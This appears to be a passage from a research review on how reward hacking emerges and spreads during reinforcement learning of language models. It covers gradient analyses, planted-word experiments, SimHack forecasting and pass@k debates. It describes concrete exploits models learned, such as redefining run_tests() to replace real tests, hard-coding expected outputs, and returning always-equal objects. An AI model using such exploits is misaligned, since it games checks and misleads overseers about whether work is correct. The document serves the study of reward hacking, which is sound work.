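When z rises, hacks are gaining on correct answers. Let g_H, g_C and g_F be the gradients of the log-probabilities of hacks, correct answers and failures with respect to the model's weights. Each gradient is the direction in which to change the weights to make that kind of answer more likely. The log-odds then change at the rate

dz/dt = p(1 − p) × [(g_H − g_C)·(g_C − g_F) + q‖g_H − g_C‖²].

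The factor p(1 − p) is zero when every answer passes, so the ratio of hacks to correct answers then stops changing.

The term q‖g_H − g_C‖² is the hack bias. Hacks contribute to the reward gradient in proportion to their share of passing answers, so a larger share strengthens the push towards more hacks. The hack bias is never negative, and it is zero if hacks and correct answers respond to the weights in exactly the same way, because training then cannot favour one over the other.

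The remaining term, (g_H − g_C)·(g_C − g_F), is correctness-to-hack leakage. It measures whether changes that favour correct answers over failures also favour hacks over correct answers. Leakage is positive if the model mainly learns from honest successes to finish with a well-formed answer, and hacks are even better formed. Learning from honest successes then favours hacks over correct answers. Leakage is negative if the model mainly learns careful arithmetic that the hacks lack.

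Hacks lose ground when leakage is negative and larger in size than the hack bias, which happens when

q < −leakage / ‖g_H − g_C‖².

For a rare exploit, q is close to zero and so is the hack bias, unless the two gradients differ enormously, so leakage largely determines whether the exploit gains or loses. Moya and colleagues consider one problem with a single answer of each kind, where every answer has its own parameter. In this case, leakage is −1 and the squared distance is 2, so hacks gain only if they are already more common than correct answers. The tilt formula, by contrast, keeps the ratio of hacks to correct answers fixed.

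### Tests of hack bias and leakage

Moya and colleagues tested the analysis on contextual bandits, tasks in which a policy makes one choice for each prompt. They used eight prompts, each with 16 correct answers, 16 hacks and 16 failures. The policy chose based on four numerical features of each answer, and two-thirds of its initial choices passed the check. Changing the features of the failures changed the leakage but not the starting odds.

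| Hacks among passing answers at the start | Initial leakage | Initial hack bias | Probability of a correct answer during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −1 | 0.4 | rose throughout |
| 30% | −1 | 1.2 | rose, then fell |
| 50% | −1 | 2.0 | fell throughout |
| 30% | +1 | 1.2 | rose briefly, then fell |
| 30% | −3 | 1.2 | rose throughout |

In the second row, correct answers became more common at first even though hacks were gaining on them, because both were replacing failures. The three rows that start with 30% hacks ended differently despite identical starting odds, so a measured hack rate alone is not enough to predict what RL will do. A small neural network gave the same results as the first three rows.

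The language-model test used Qwen2-0.5B, a small open model, with ordinary sampled GRPO and no KL penalty. The model had to replace each of six digits with a pair of digits according to a rule, but the check covered only the final pair. Each prompt included a hint whose final pair was correct and whose earlier digits were wrong, so copying it was a hack. In the last stage of SFT, 30% of the demonstrations were correct, 30% copied the hint and 40% failed.

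After SFT, the model answered correctly 30.5% of the time and hacked 39.1% of the time. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of correct answers and hacks, so their mix did not directly set the starting rates. After 20 rounds of RL and only 320 sampled answers, the average over five runs was 2.2% correct answers and 97.2% hacks. A warm-start with 40% correct answers, 40% hacks and 20% failures led to 0.5% correct answers and 98.3% hacks.

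These results fit the prediction that a common hack can reinforce itself. They do not test a rare exploit, since hacks outnumbered correct answers before RL in both cases. They do not isolate the effect of the starting odds either, because changing the demonstrations also changed the gradients.

### Learning shared across problems

In *Wrong the Same Way*, Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) studied how updates on one problem change a model's answers to others, using a transformer with about 100,000 parameters and 64 multiplication problems. Because the answers had two digits, the researchers could compute the exact probability of every possible answer. For each problem, the check always accepted the correct product and one designated wrong answer. The researchers varied how many problems shared the same accepted wrong answer.

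Before RL, 12.8% of passing answers were wrong, averaged over the problems. When each accepted wrong answer worked on only one problem, RL reduced this share to 2.5%. When a single wrong answer worked on all 64 problems, the share averaged 16.0% after RL, but ranged from 2% to 56% across runs. At three times the learning rate, wrong answers' share rose in all ten runs when one answer worked on every problem, by an average of 60 percentage points, and still fell when each worked on only one.

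To check that shared weights caused the difference, Li and colleagues gave every problem its own copy of the same starting model. With separate copies, the number of problems that accepted a wrong answer had almost no effect. Even the wrong answer that every problem accepted became less common, and 95.9% of answers were correct.

The mechanism follows from subtracting the average reward. Let V be the pass rate, and suppose that a wrong answer is equally likely on every problem but passes on only a share u of them. It has an advantage of 1 − V where it passes and −V where it fails. If updates transfer equally between problems, the average push is

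u(1 − V) − (1 − u)V = u − V.

With a pass rate of 50%, RL makes a wrong answer less likely if it works on a quarter of the problems and more likely if it works on three-quarters. The pass rate rises during training, so the same wrong answer can become more likely early on and less likely later. An exploit such as overwriting the test file works on every problem, so this effect keeps making it more likely until the model passes everything. Li and colleagues suggest that this may explain why some studies find that RL amplifies hacking and others do not, but they have not tested the idea on those studies' models.

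In practice, a wrong answer is usually more likely on some problems than on others, depending on the warm-start. RL's effect on it then depends on how much of its probability falls on problems where it passes, weighted by how strongly updates transfer between problems. In the main experiment, SFT had taught each wrong answer mostly on problems where it would pass. A wrong answer that worked on a quarter of the problems had 68% of its total probability there, so training on the other problems did little to suppress it. In another experiment, SFT spread one wrong answer almost evenly over all the problems. At the default learning rate, RL then suppressed it whenever it failed on at least one problem. Demonstrations that use an exploit only where it works may therefore make the exploit harder for RL to remove.

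A KL penalty can also preserve hacks that sharing would otherwise suppress. When each hack was a wrong answer that worked on only one problem, raising the penalty coefficient β to 0.3 kept the fraction of hacks at its starting level and cut accuracy from 97.8% to 82.1%.

The formula u − V leaves out other effects of sharing that Li and colleagues found to be about as large. A fuller version using the measured probabilities and gradients predicted the direction of the total effect from other problems in 70% of individual cases. They also used a tiny model and planted the exploits in it.

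Some evidence from larger models suggests that exploits differ in how well they spread. In *SimHack*, Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026) trained language models on coding problems that showed example tests in the prompt. At first, incorrect programs that happened to pass the examples were fairly common, and programs that clearly hard-coded the expected outputs were much rarer, but hard-coding eventually dominated. A rarer exploit can therefore overtake a more common one if it transfers better between problems.

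### What the warm-start sets

The warm-start sets the initial odds of hacks against correct answers, the success rate on each problem, and how similarly hacks and correct answers respond to changes in the weights. It also affects which problems an exploit is likely to appear on. One set of demonstrations can change all of these. For example, demonstrating honest solutions to hard problems can make groups with a lone hack less common, but it may also raise or lower the leakage between hacks and correct answers.

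The spread of an exploit also depends on group size, problem order and learning rate, which the warm-start does not set. Larger groups sample rare exploits sooner, and Deng and colleagues measured earlier takeovers with them. They also found that starting with easy problems can make the takeover happen earlier, possibly because the hard problems are then concentrated late in training and produce few correct answers to compete with hacks. In the multiplication experiments, the learning rate could reverse the outcome. Wrong answers that worked on one problem declined in all ten runs at each of the three lowest learning rates and grew in all ten at each of the two highest.

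Auditing accepted answers can also reverse the outcome. Moya and colleagues started from the Qwen2-0.5B model that ended with 2.2% correct answers under GRPO and added a correction based on audits. The share of correct answers rose to 97.2% when they audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited a quarter of them.

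## Measurements of whether the initial rate of an exploit predicts when it takes over

In measured runs with the same training recipe, an exploit that starts out more common usually takes over sooner, as theory suggests. Theory also suggests that the recipe can change the outcome, and runs with the same model and exploit support this. Changing the problems, their order or the learning rate can double the delay, or keep the exploit from taking over before training ends.

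### An exploit that nobody demonstrated

RL can make an exploit common even if no one has trained the model to use it. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 992 LeetCode programming problems. Each prompt mentioned that a function called run_tests() would evaluate the solution, but did not show the function or invite the model to write one. If the model's answer defined its own run_tests(), it replaced the real tests. Some of the model's versions contained only a return statement, and others printed results without checking them. Passing the tests earned 3 points whether the solution was correct or the tests were fake, so the reward did not favour the exploit over a correct solution.

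In an earlier version of this environment, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of its answers before RL, so a spot check of 100 answers would find no hack 91% of the time. Hacking then rose sharply within about 80 to 100 steps in every run. The trained model hacked 79% of the time on new problems, and in another 14% of cases it replaced the tests even though its solution was correct. In the later version, hacks eventually outnumbered correct answers in all ten runs, which differed in the order of the data.

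Problem difficulty also mattered. The model could initially solve about 20% of the standard set. When Wong and colleagues used an easier set of the same size, with an initial success rate of 49%, only six of ten runs hacked, and hacking started about 70 steps later on average. Extending the runs on the easier set from 400 to 800 steps made little difference, so the four honest runs seem to have settled on honest solutions rather than just being slow to find the exploit. The initial hack rate may also differ between the two sets, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of difficulty.

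### Planting words of known rarity

Prime Intellect's *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026) describes a more direct test of the initial rate. Researchers at the company, which provides tools for RL, asked Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write a story about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word. The training reward was

(1 − w) × visible score + w × hidden score,

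where the visible score measures the stated task, the hidden score is 1 if the word appears and 0 otherwise, and w is the weight on the hidden score. Each word had its own run of 100 steps, with 128 answers per step.

| Rewarded word | Stories with the word before RL | Expected number in a batch of 128 | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 (47.7% at step 100) |
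| copper | 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 2 | 18 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| whisper | 83.59% | 107 | 0 |

The words took over in the order their initial rates predict, but the same ratio between rates made a bigger difference for rarer words. "Forgotten" was initially five times as common as "midnight", and its takeover came 7 steps sooner. "Midnight" was five times as common as "copper", and its takeover came 27 steps sooner. The delay starts to grow faster when the initial rate falls to about one example per batch on average.

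A simple model in *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) helps explain this by splitting the delay into two parts. The first is the wait for a group with both a success and a failure. When successes are rare, the expected wait is roughly inversely proportional to the initial success rate. The second is the number of useful updates needed after that, which grows only logarithmically as the initial rate falls. The wait for the first mixed group makes up most of the delay for rare words, but common words have hardly any wait, so each doubling of their initial rate saves a similar number of steps, which Prime Intellect puts at three to five.

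The three lowest rates are very uncertain. All six percentages are multiples of 1/640, so the researchers probably searched 640 stories and found "Tuesday" once, "copper" twice and "ocean" three times. One occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.9%. The table also gives only one result per word, so it doesn't show how much the results would vary across repeated runs.

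Besides rarity, the words differ in how easily they fit into a forest story. "Copper" can describe a key or the colour of leaves. To fit in "Tuesday", the model began to write different kinds of stories, and the share of stories containing "iron" rose by 20 percentage points. Part of the delay for "Tuesday" may come from this larger change rather than from the word's low initial rate.

### The claim that no exploit is too rare

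Prime Intellect concludes that hacks have "no rarity floor" and that rare ones just take longer to emerge. The experiment supports this only for words as common as "Tuesday". At its measured initial rate, "Tuesday" would appear about 20 times in the run's 12,800 answers. A one-in-a-million behaviour would have a 1.3% chance of appearing at all, so a run of this length can't show whether RL would amplify it.

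*RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues, 2026) provides a better test. The researchers trained small language models from scratch on nine million games where a player must get past obstacles such as a locked chest. The key usually opens the chest, but after it has failed twice, the other tool is more likely to work. The researchers could make switching at the right time almost as rare as they liked before RL began by changing how often the games showed it. This is a legitimate skill and not an exploit, but GRPO uses only the rewards, so the same reasoning about rarity applies.

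RL learned the switch in 21 of 30 runs when it made up 1 in 23 of the relevant decisions in the training games, but in none of 90 runs when it made up 1 in 232 or fewer. In those 90 runs, RL reduced the switch's remaining probability by between a quarter and a half, because the model kept earning rewards with the key. This fits the earlier theoretical result that common successes can make a rare behaviour less likely when it is not in the sample.

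Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues then gave the 1-in-232 models four or eight times as much training, and 15 of 20 runs learned the switch, so the apparent minimum initial rate had been a result of limited training. The best predictor of whether a run learned the switch was the expected number of groups, over the whole run, in which at least one attempt makes the switch and wins. In 400 runs, the chance of learning the switch was 10% with about 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35 and 90% with 80.

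Applied to Qwen3-4B's initial rate of 0.09%, the same calculation gives about 92 groups containing a hack or an attempted hack over 400 steps, each with 16 groups of 16. For a one-in-a-million exploit, it gives 0.1. Almost every run in the game succeeded in the range that includes 92, and all ten coding runs did hack. The match may be a coincidence, because the threshold of 35 comes from one game and one recipe. A lower learning rate raised the threshold two- or threefold, and a KL penalty raised it by about half.

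Chance matters most near the threshold. In the first 210 runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine obstacles tested, 53 learned it for all nine, and 19 learned it for some. Two runs with the same settings could end on opposite sides. Progress also builds up before it becomes visible. Splitting a fixed budget into restarts from the original model reduced the number of seeds that ever succeeded from nine of ten with no split to three of ten with eight restarts. A long run is therefore more likely to amplify a rare exploit than several short ones with the same total number of samples.

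### How the visible task competes with the exploit

In another set of Prime Intellect's experiments, the hidden word was always "silver" and only the scoring of the visible task changed. The model had to write short texts that followed up to nine rules, such as using no commas or writing exactly five sentences.

| Scoring of the visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half the answers had "silver" |
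|---|---|---|
| must satisfy every rule | stuck near 0 | 38 |
| only the easiest rule counts | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| must satisfy any one rule | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| average over all nine rules | rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| average over seven rules | rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

With the same model and the same hidden word, "silver", the slowest takeover took twice as long as the fastest. The word spread slowest when the model could still improve at the task. If every answer in a group gets the same visible score, only the hidden word makes some answers earn more reward than others. Adding a rule against the letter "v" made hacking worse. The rule limited how far the visible score could rise, and the model then broke the rule to collect the hidden reward.

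The rewards explain why this seems to conflict with the LeetCode runs, where easier problems meant less hacking. In those runs, overwriting a test earns nothing extra once a model solves every problem. In the planted-word task, the hidden reward is added to the visible one, so a model with a perfect visible score can still gain by adding the word. Mastering the task therefore protects against exploits that replace honest work, but not against those that earn extra reward.

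Instructions in the prompt also changed the timing. "Silver" took off at step 64 without such instructions, at step 41 when the model was told not to write about metals or metallic colours, and at step 51 when it was told that it could optimise for any scoring pattern. With the 3B version of the model, the ban again made hacking faster, but with the permission the model did not hack within 100 steps. Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals makes "silver" more likely in small models. If so, the ban worked by raising the initial rate, but confirming this would require measuring that rate under each prompt.

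### SimHack: many recipes for the same loophole

Deng and colleagues collected far more data on coding exploits: 325 runs under 33 recipes, with over 19 million answers. A recipe is a starting model, a set of problems in a certain order, and settings such as the learning rate and group size. The starting models were Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B. The exploit was replacing the run_tests() function in 305 runs and hard-coding the answers to example tests in the other 20.

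They set the threshold for onset at 50% and used the final step as the onset for runs that never reached it. They also counted answers that solve the problem but replace the tests with weaker ones, whereas Wong and colleagues do not count these as hacks. Onsets from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

In some comparisons, the policy that hacked more before RL took much longer to reach a 50% hack rate. This is good evidence that the initial rate isn't enough to predict onset, but weaker evidence about how much the initial rate matters, because there were only two starting models and two loopholes. Policies with different initial rates therefore also differed in size, in the kind of exploit or in the problems they trained on.

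The recipe had large effects even when the starting model was the same. For one recipe, with a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ instead of 7 × 10⁻⁵, both the simulator and a sample of real runs predicted the onset with zero error. This is probably because almost none of these runs reached 50%, so their onsets were all recorded as the final step. If so, roughly halving the learning rate kept an exploit from becoming dominant during a run of that length.

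### How the simulator makes its predictions

SimHack predicts onset without training the language model. For each problem it stores the probability of a correct answer, a hack and any other failure. A simulated step has three parts:

1. The simulator picks the problems that the recipe schedules for that step and draws a group of outcomes for each from the stored probabilities.
2. It scores each outcome relative to the rest of its group, as GRPO does.
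3. It uses these scores to update the probabilities for every problem, including those not in the batch.

For the last part, the simulator needs to know how a hack or a correct answer on one problem affects behaviour on another. It learns this from real runs. The probabilities for a problem after t steps are

softmax(Z₀ + Δₜ),

where Z₀ contains the initial log-odds of correct answers and hacks against other failures, and Δₜ is the total change that RL has caused. Leaving out a smoothing term, each step changes Δ according to

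Δₜ₊₁ = (1 + ηAₜ)Δₜ + ηbₜ.

Here η is the learning rate, and Aₜ and bₜ depend on the sampled outcomes. Aₜ strengthens or weakens changes that have already happened, while bₜ lets a success on one problem start a change on another. Because the sampling is random, repeating the simulation gives a range of possible onsets.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the 0.6B model and used it to predict the median onset under eight recipes for the 4B model. The predictions were off by 11.3% on average, and the rank correlation between predicted and actual onsets was 0.85. Using five real runs of each recipe to predict five more was less accurate, with an average error of 23.5% and a correlation of 0.67, because runs under the same recipe vary so much by chance. The ten small runs used only about as much computing time as three runs of the larger model.

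Researchers can then use the simulator to compare recipes before a full run. The researchers designed several problem orders by hand to delay hacking, chose the four that did best in simulation and tested them in real training. Onset came 96.6% later on average than with four simpler orders, such as random or easiest first. The share of correct, honest answers before onset was also 4.7% higher in relative terms. The researchers did not train on the hand-designed orders that did worse in simulation, so the comparison does not separate the simulator's contribution from that of the hand design.

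SimHack can only predict known, detectable exploits. It needs earlier runs in which the exploit spread on the same pool of problems, and it cannot represent a new kind of hack. Very rare exploits are a problem even when they are known. The researchers measured the initial rates for the overwriting loophole by sampling 1,024 answers per problem. If none of the answers was a hack, the simulator replaced the zero with a small positive number, so the prediction for that problem depends partly on an arbitrary value.

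### Initial rate and recipe together

The planted-word study and SimHack varied different things, so their findings about the initial rate conflict less than they seem to. The planted-word runs varied the initial rate about 500-fold while keeping the recipe fixed. SimHack's eight test recipes all used the same starting model and loophole, so differences in the starting policy could not explain why some led to earlier onsets than others. The simulator still needs the starting policy as an input, since Z₀ enters every prediction.

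The number of successful groups depends on both the initial rate and the recipe. The initial rate determines how likely a group is to contain the rare behaviour, and the recipe determines how many groups there are and how many successes it takes for the behaviour to spread. This also explains why group size had opposite effects in two studies. Larger groups led to earlier onsets in SimHack's data, where Deng and colleagues kept the number of problems per step the same, so larger groups meant more answers in total. In the game with the locked chest, larger groups made learning the rare switch less likely, because Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues kept the total number of attempts the same, so larger groups meant fewer groups. With 102,400 attempts, nine of ten runs learned the switch in groups of 4 or 16, but only one of ten did in groups of 256.

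A warm-start can change how quickly RL raises a model's score without changing the initial score. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives an example involving conversational quality. The developers rewrote the reasoning in their SFT examples for multi-turn chat to make it shorter and less formulaic. The model's score before RL stayed the same, but it then rose much faster with an identical RL recipe. Whether the same happens with hack rates is unknown, but if it does, that would help explain SimHack's exceptions.

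### Estimating rates too low to measure

Even measuring the initial rate of a rare exploit takes many samples. SimHack's measurement for the overwriting loophole took about a million answers, some 17 times as many as an average training run in its dataset. EleutherAI tried to estimate low rates from fewer samples, using a statistical method called importance sampling. The researchers fine-tuned a copy of the model on exploits, gave the opening words of the copy's reasoning to the original model as the start of its own reasoning, and recorded how often the original model went on to hack. They then weighted each hack by p(y)/q(y), where p(y) is the probability that the original model would write the opening y on its own and q(y) is the probability that the copy would.

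They tested this on GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, while training it to exploit coding problems.

| Checkpoint | Estimated hack rate | Measured hack rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0000003% | 0.029% |
| 6 | 0.005% | 0.30% |
| 15 | 0.000005% | 0.45% |
| 44 | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| 100 | 110% | 44% |

The first estimate is about 100,000 times too low. An error that large would make it useless to compare the hack rate with the number of answers in a run. At the estimated rate, there would be a 2% chance of seeing even one hack in the 5.3 million answers sampled during R1-Zero's training, while at the measured rate there would be about 1,500.

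The method's early estimates were far too low because it used openings that announce an exploit, while most early exploits were accidental. At checkpoint 15, 62.5% of the observed exploits came after reasoning that contained no word such as "exploit", "cheat" or "bypass". The model had reasoned normally and then happened to write code that exploited the test. By checkpoint 44, this was true of only 16.7%.

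The trend in the estimates was more useful. The researchers used it to try to predict, from the first few checkpoints, which kinds of exploit would eventually exceed a 10% rate. With data up to about checkpoint 14, this method ranked every kind that did above every kind that did not, for a score of 1.00, where chance gives 0.5. Measuring the probability of example exploits did no better than chance. But the test had only 16 cases, and it was easy because eight of the ten negative ones came from models that had never trained on exploits. The training was also SFT, not RL, and EleutherAI warns that the result may not carry over to predicting which exploits emerge within a single RL run.

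### Asking the model about known hacks

Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, looked for warning signs in what a model can explain about hacks, an ability they call PRIME. They trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct by RL on programming problems with three known loopholes. One lets the model return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer.

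At each checkpoint, the researchers showed the model a fixed set of hacks and asked whether each one solved the task, whether an incomplete set of tests would accept it, and how it could pass without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers from 0 to 5. The PRIME score is the share of hacks for which the model scored at least 4 on all three questions.

The PRIME score passed 0.35 around step 124, and the hack rate settled above 25% around step 164. This 40-step lead depends on the two thresholds. The researchers chose 0.35 for descriptive purposes, but they report the same order with nearby values. Comparing checkpoints with similar hack rates gives stronger evidence that the score helps predict near-term hacking beyond what the current hack rate predicts. Among checkpoints hacking less than 5% of the time, those with a high score reached an average hack rate of 37%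 twenty steps later, while those with a low score reached 5%. Checkpoints already hacking 15–30% of the time but with a low score reached only 25%.

It is less clear that understanding the exploit causes the later hacking. In an example from step 40, the model already used the always-equal object but described it as a correct solution. Across the fixed hacks, the share of its reasoning that described them as correct fell from 82% at step 40 to 14% at step 200. Like EleutherAI's accidental exploits, this suggests that models can start hacking before they recognise it as hacking. The PRIME score may rise partly because RL had already rewarded occasional hacks for many steps. However, removing the directions associated with PRIME from the model's internal activations cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely changed its accuracy on ordinary coding, so the ability does seem to contribute.

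Beigi and colleagues also took a model that hacked about 40% of the time and trained it on the true reward for 80 steps. Its hack rate fell to 3%, but its PRIME score hardly changed. When they restored the flawed reward, hacking returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run. The model had kept its knowledge of the exploit, which may have sped up the return. But at a 3% hack rate, almost every batch still contains hacks for RL to reinforce. In the planted-word study, a word that started at 1.56% took over in 18 steps. The remaining hack rate could therefore explain much of the rebound by itself.

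The PRIME score also separates knowledge of an exploit from its use in models with different earlier training, so a high score does not directly measure how much a model will hack. After the same RL, instruction-tuned versions of three 7–8B models had higher scores than their base versions. Llama 3 8B Instruct had the highest score of all, at 0.82, but hacked 48% of the time, while the 14B Qwen model scored 0.78 and hacked 65% of the time.

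Unlike SimHack, PRIME can't compare recipes in advance, because it needs checkpoints from the run it is forecasting. It also needs examples of the hacks. All the evidence comes from coding tasks with loopholes the researchers knew about.

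## Controlled experiments on ordinary skills: amplification or new behaviour

RL reinforces exploits and ordinary skills alike, so experiments on ordinary skills help show how far it can move a model from its starting policy. These experiments are also easier to control, because researchers can train small models on data they choose and check the answers exactly. In some of them, RL only made existing kinds of answer more common. In others, it led to solutions that the starting policy had not produced in a thousand attempts, but these solutions combined steps the model could already perform.

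### One answer format displaces the others

*Echo Chamber* (Zhao, Meterez et al., 2025) trained models with 150 million and 1 billion parameters from scratch, in order to know exactly what they had seen before RL. The pretraining text mixed general mathematical documents with worked problems from up to three datasets, so there was no separate SFT stage. Each dataset has a recognisable format. TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 solve problems in two different styles of code, and OpenMathInstruct2 uses ordinary prose. RL then trained the models on grade-school word problems and rewarded only a correct final answer.

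A 150M model trained on all three datasets switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within its first pass over the RL problems. Its accuracy rose fastest during the switch. Every mixture of datasets led to a similar collapse onto one format, though which format varied.

RL usually favoured the format that was most accurate beforehand, even if it was not the most common. In one mixture, 62% of the model's initial answers used OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% used TinyGSM's, yet TinyGSM's became dominant. But when Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, OpenMathInstruct1's format became dominant and accuracy dropped, even though the initial shares had barely changed and TinyGSM's answers were still more accurate at the start.

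Model size also affected which format became dominant during RL. On the three-dataset mixture, the 1B model shifted to prose, although before RL prose was its rarest format and less accurate than TinyGSM's code. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a larger model is better able to solve problems in prose. If so, how much a format can improve during RL may matter more than its initial accuracy.

The exponential tilt preserves the ratio between equally rewarded answers, so it does not predict this collapse. The path of training must therefore have favoured one format. With a stronger KL penalty, weighted 0.01 instead of 0.001, the 150M model kept some prose answers and reached similar accuracy.

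Some of the improvement came from sources other than switching format. A 150M model pretrained on TinyGSM alone also became more accurate under RL. The 1B model with all three datasets improved from 33.4% to 43.8% on MATH-500, a harder set of problems not used in RL.

### Counting solutions over many attempts

The best-known argument that RL only amplifies existing behaviour uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Suppose that before RL, a model solves one problem in 10% of attempts and another in 1%. After RL, it solves the first in 90% of attempts and never solves the second. Its pass@1 rises from 5.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the original model almost certainly solves the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, so its pass@256 is 96%, compared with 50% for the RL-trained model. The original model has the higher pass@k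 from 18 attempts onward.

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) found this crossover in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. On the Minerva mathematics benchmark, a 32B base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL-trained version at k = 128. The base models also assigned reasonably high probability to the RL-trained models' reasoning. Yue and colleagues conclude that the RL methods of the time helped models find their existing solutions more efficiently but did not add new ones, whereas distillation from a stronger teacher could.

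*Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) reports the same pattern for models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, as does *The Invisible Leash* (2025) for six pairs of base and RL-trained models. In the second paper, the RL-trained models could still solve 93–99% of the questions their base models could solve, but they generally lost more questions than they gained. One of them, ProRL, came from an unusually long RL run. On puzzles about counting legs, it was right 28% of the time on its first attempt, compared with 4% for its base model. With 1,024 attempts, the base model solved 40% of the puzzles and ProRL 30%.

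### Lucky guesses and lost problems

*Beyond Pass@k* (2025) argues that when a task has a limited set of possible answers, such as mathematics with numerical results, a model may solve a problem once in a thousand attempts without any reasoning. AIME, a competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, is an extreme case. *The Invisible Leash* reports that the base model solved 93.3% of one year's problems within 8,192 attempts, while ProRL solved 83.3%. Picking numbers at random would solve nearly every problem in that many attempts, so this gap is weak evidence about reasoning.

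*Beyond Pass@k* instead proposes Cover@τ, the share of problems on which at least a fraction τ of the answers are correct. In the two-problem example, both models score 50% at a τ of 5%. At a τ of 50%, the original model scores zero and the RL-trained model still scores 50%. The measure rules out most lucky guesses, but it also ignores the rare solutions needed to learn what RL could find and amplify.

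Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read some of the reasoning themselves. On grade-school problems that the base model solved in fewer than 5% of attempts, it produced at least one correct answer with valid reasoning for 24 of 25 problems. The RL-trained model's count was 23 of 25. On hard AIME problems, the counts were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the RL-trained model. Guessing also cannot explain the crossover in programming, because a program is very unlikely to pass all the tests by luck.

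*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) reaches a different result with a larger, automated check. It counts an answer only if another language model also judges the reasoning correct. On this measure, a 32B model scored higher than its base model even at large k. This result depends on how accurately the judging model identifies valid reasoning, while the manual check covered only about 30 problems per model.

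A later statistical test, *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), used 1,060 new competition problems and confirmed the crossover in two 1.5B models but not in two 7B models. Even where the crossover occurred, RL had improved average results at nearly every level of difficulty. The loss came from the 2–3% of solvable problems on which the model kept repeating one wrong answer. In separate controlled runs, the GRPO model fell behind the base model from about 200 attempts per problem onwards, but the SFT model stayed ahead throughout.

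*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) offers an explanation for such losses. On problems the base model rarely solves, RL may settle on a common wrong answer before it samples a correct one. Whether an exploit spreads likewise depends on whether RL samples the rare behaviour before it settles on a common one.

A pass@k test with large k can show that a behaviour was already present before RL, but it cannot rule out that RL will find an exploit missing from the samples. A solution that doesn't appear in 1,024 attempts may still have a probability of one in 10,000, and R1-Zero's RL run sampled millions of answers.

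### Rare correct moves and common wrong ones

In chess, researchers can directly measure the probability a model assigns to each move instead of waiting for the move to appear. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games. They then used SFT to teach the models to write out possible continuations before choosing a move. In the RL stage, the models solved puzzles and earned a reward only if every move matched the solution.

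On easy puzzles, RL mostly strengthened correct moves that were already likely under the SFT model. On hard puzzles, it more often raised a correct move from below 5% probability into the model's top three, but it also more often strengthened wrong moves. The strengthening of wrong moves helps explain why pass@1 rose while pass@16 stayed nearly flat in the larger models. A wrong move never earns reward in these puzzles, so its probability presumably rose because updates on other puzzles changed the same weights.

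A move with a probability just under 5% would turn up about once in 20 attempts, which is not very rare for RL. The chess results show that RL can reverse a model's preferences, but they are weaker evidence that it can find behaviour the model almost never produces.

Models with a lower pretraining loss, meaning they predicted human moves better, scored higher after RL. This relationship became tighter with more RL compute, as the rank correlation went from 0.93 to 0.99 in magnitude. Most runs ended before performance levelled off, so they don't fully establish whether models with a higher pretraining loss would reach a lower final level or just improve more slowly. Shen and colleagues could estimate the final level for the 20M models, and it also depended on pretraining loss. They found a similar pattern in a 1B language model trained on mathematics.

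### A strategy that the demonstrations left out

Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026), in *Select and Improve*, changed the SFT demonstrations. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on arithmetic with eleven numbers, shuffling the numbers' names for each problem so that the model could not rely on familiar sums. In evaluation problems, the model is given a starting number and a series of operations and has to find the result. In inversion problems, it is given the result and has to find the starting number.

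The first set of demonstrations worked forward through the operations on every problem, which is easy for evaluation problems but awkward for inversion problems. The second worked backward on every problem, and the third chose between the two methods at random, using each half the time. SFT used problems with two to five steps, and RL used problems with six to nine. The table gives accuracy on the longer problems.

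| Demonstrations | Evaluation, before and after RL | Inversion, before and after RL |
|---|---|---|
| Forward only | 97.1% → 99.3% | 10.7% → 11.0% |
| Backward only | 11.9% → 11.6% | 38.9% → 96.0% |
| Both methods | 64.3% → 97.1% | 27.1% → 94.1% |

When both methods were available, the model learned within about 40 steps of RL to choose the right one for each kind of problem. Unlike the models in *Echo Chamber*, it kept both methods, because each was better on half of the problems. When it had only one method, it made no progress on the problems that method did not suit. Its accuracy on those problems was close to the 9% expected from guessing among eleven numbers, so RL may have had few real successes to reinforce.

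Here the warm-start affected the outcome as well as the speed, at least within runs of 500 to 1,000 steps. After SFT, all three models got about 80% of the shorter problems right, so those scores did not predict the difference in outcome.

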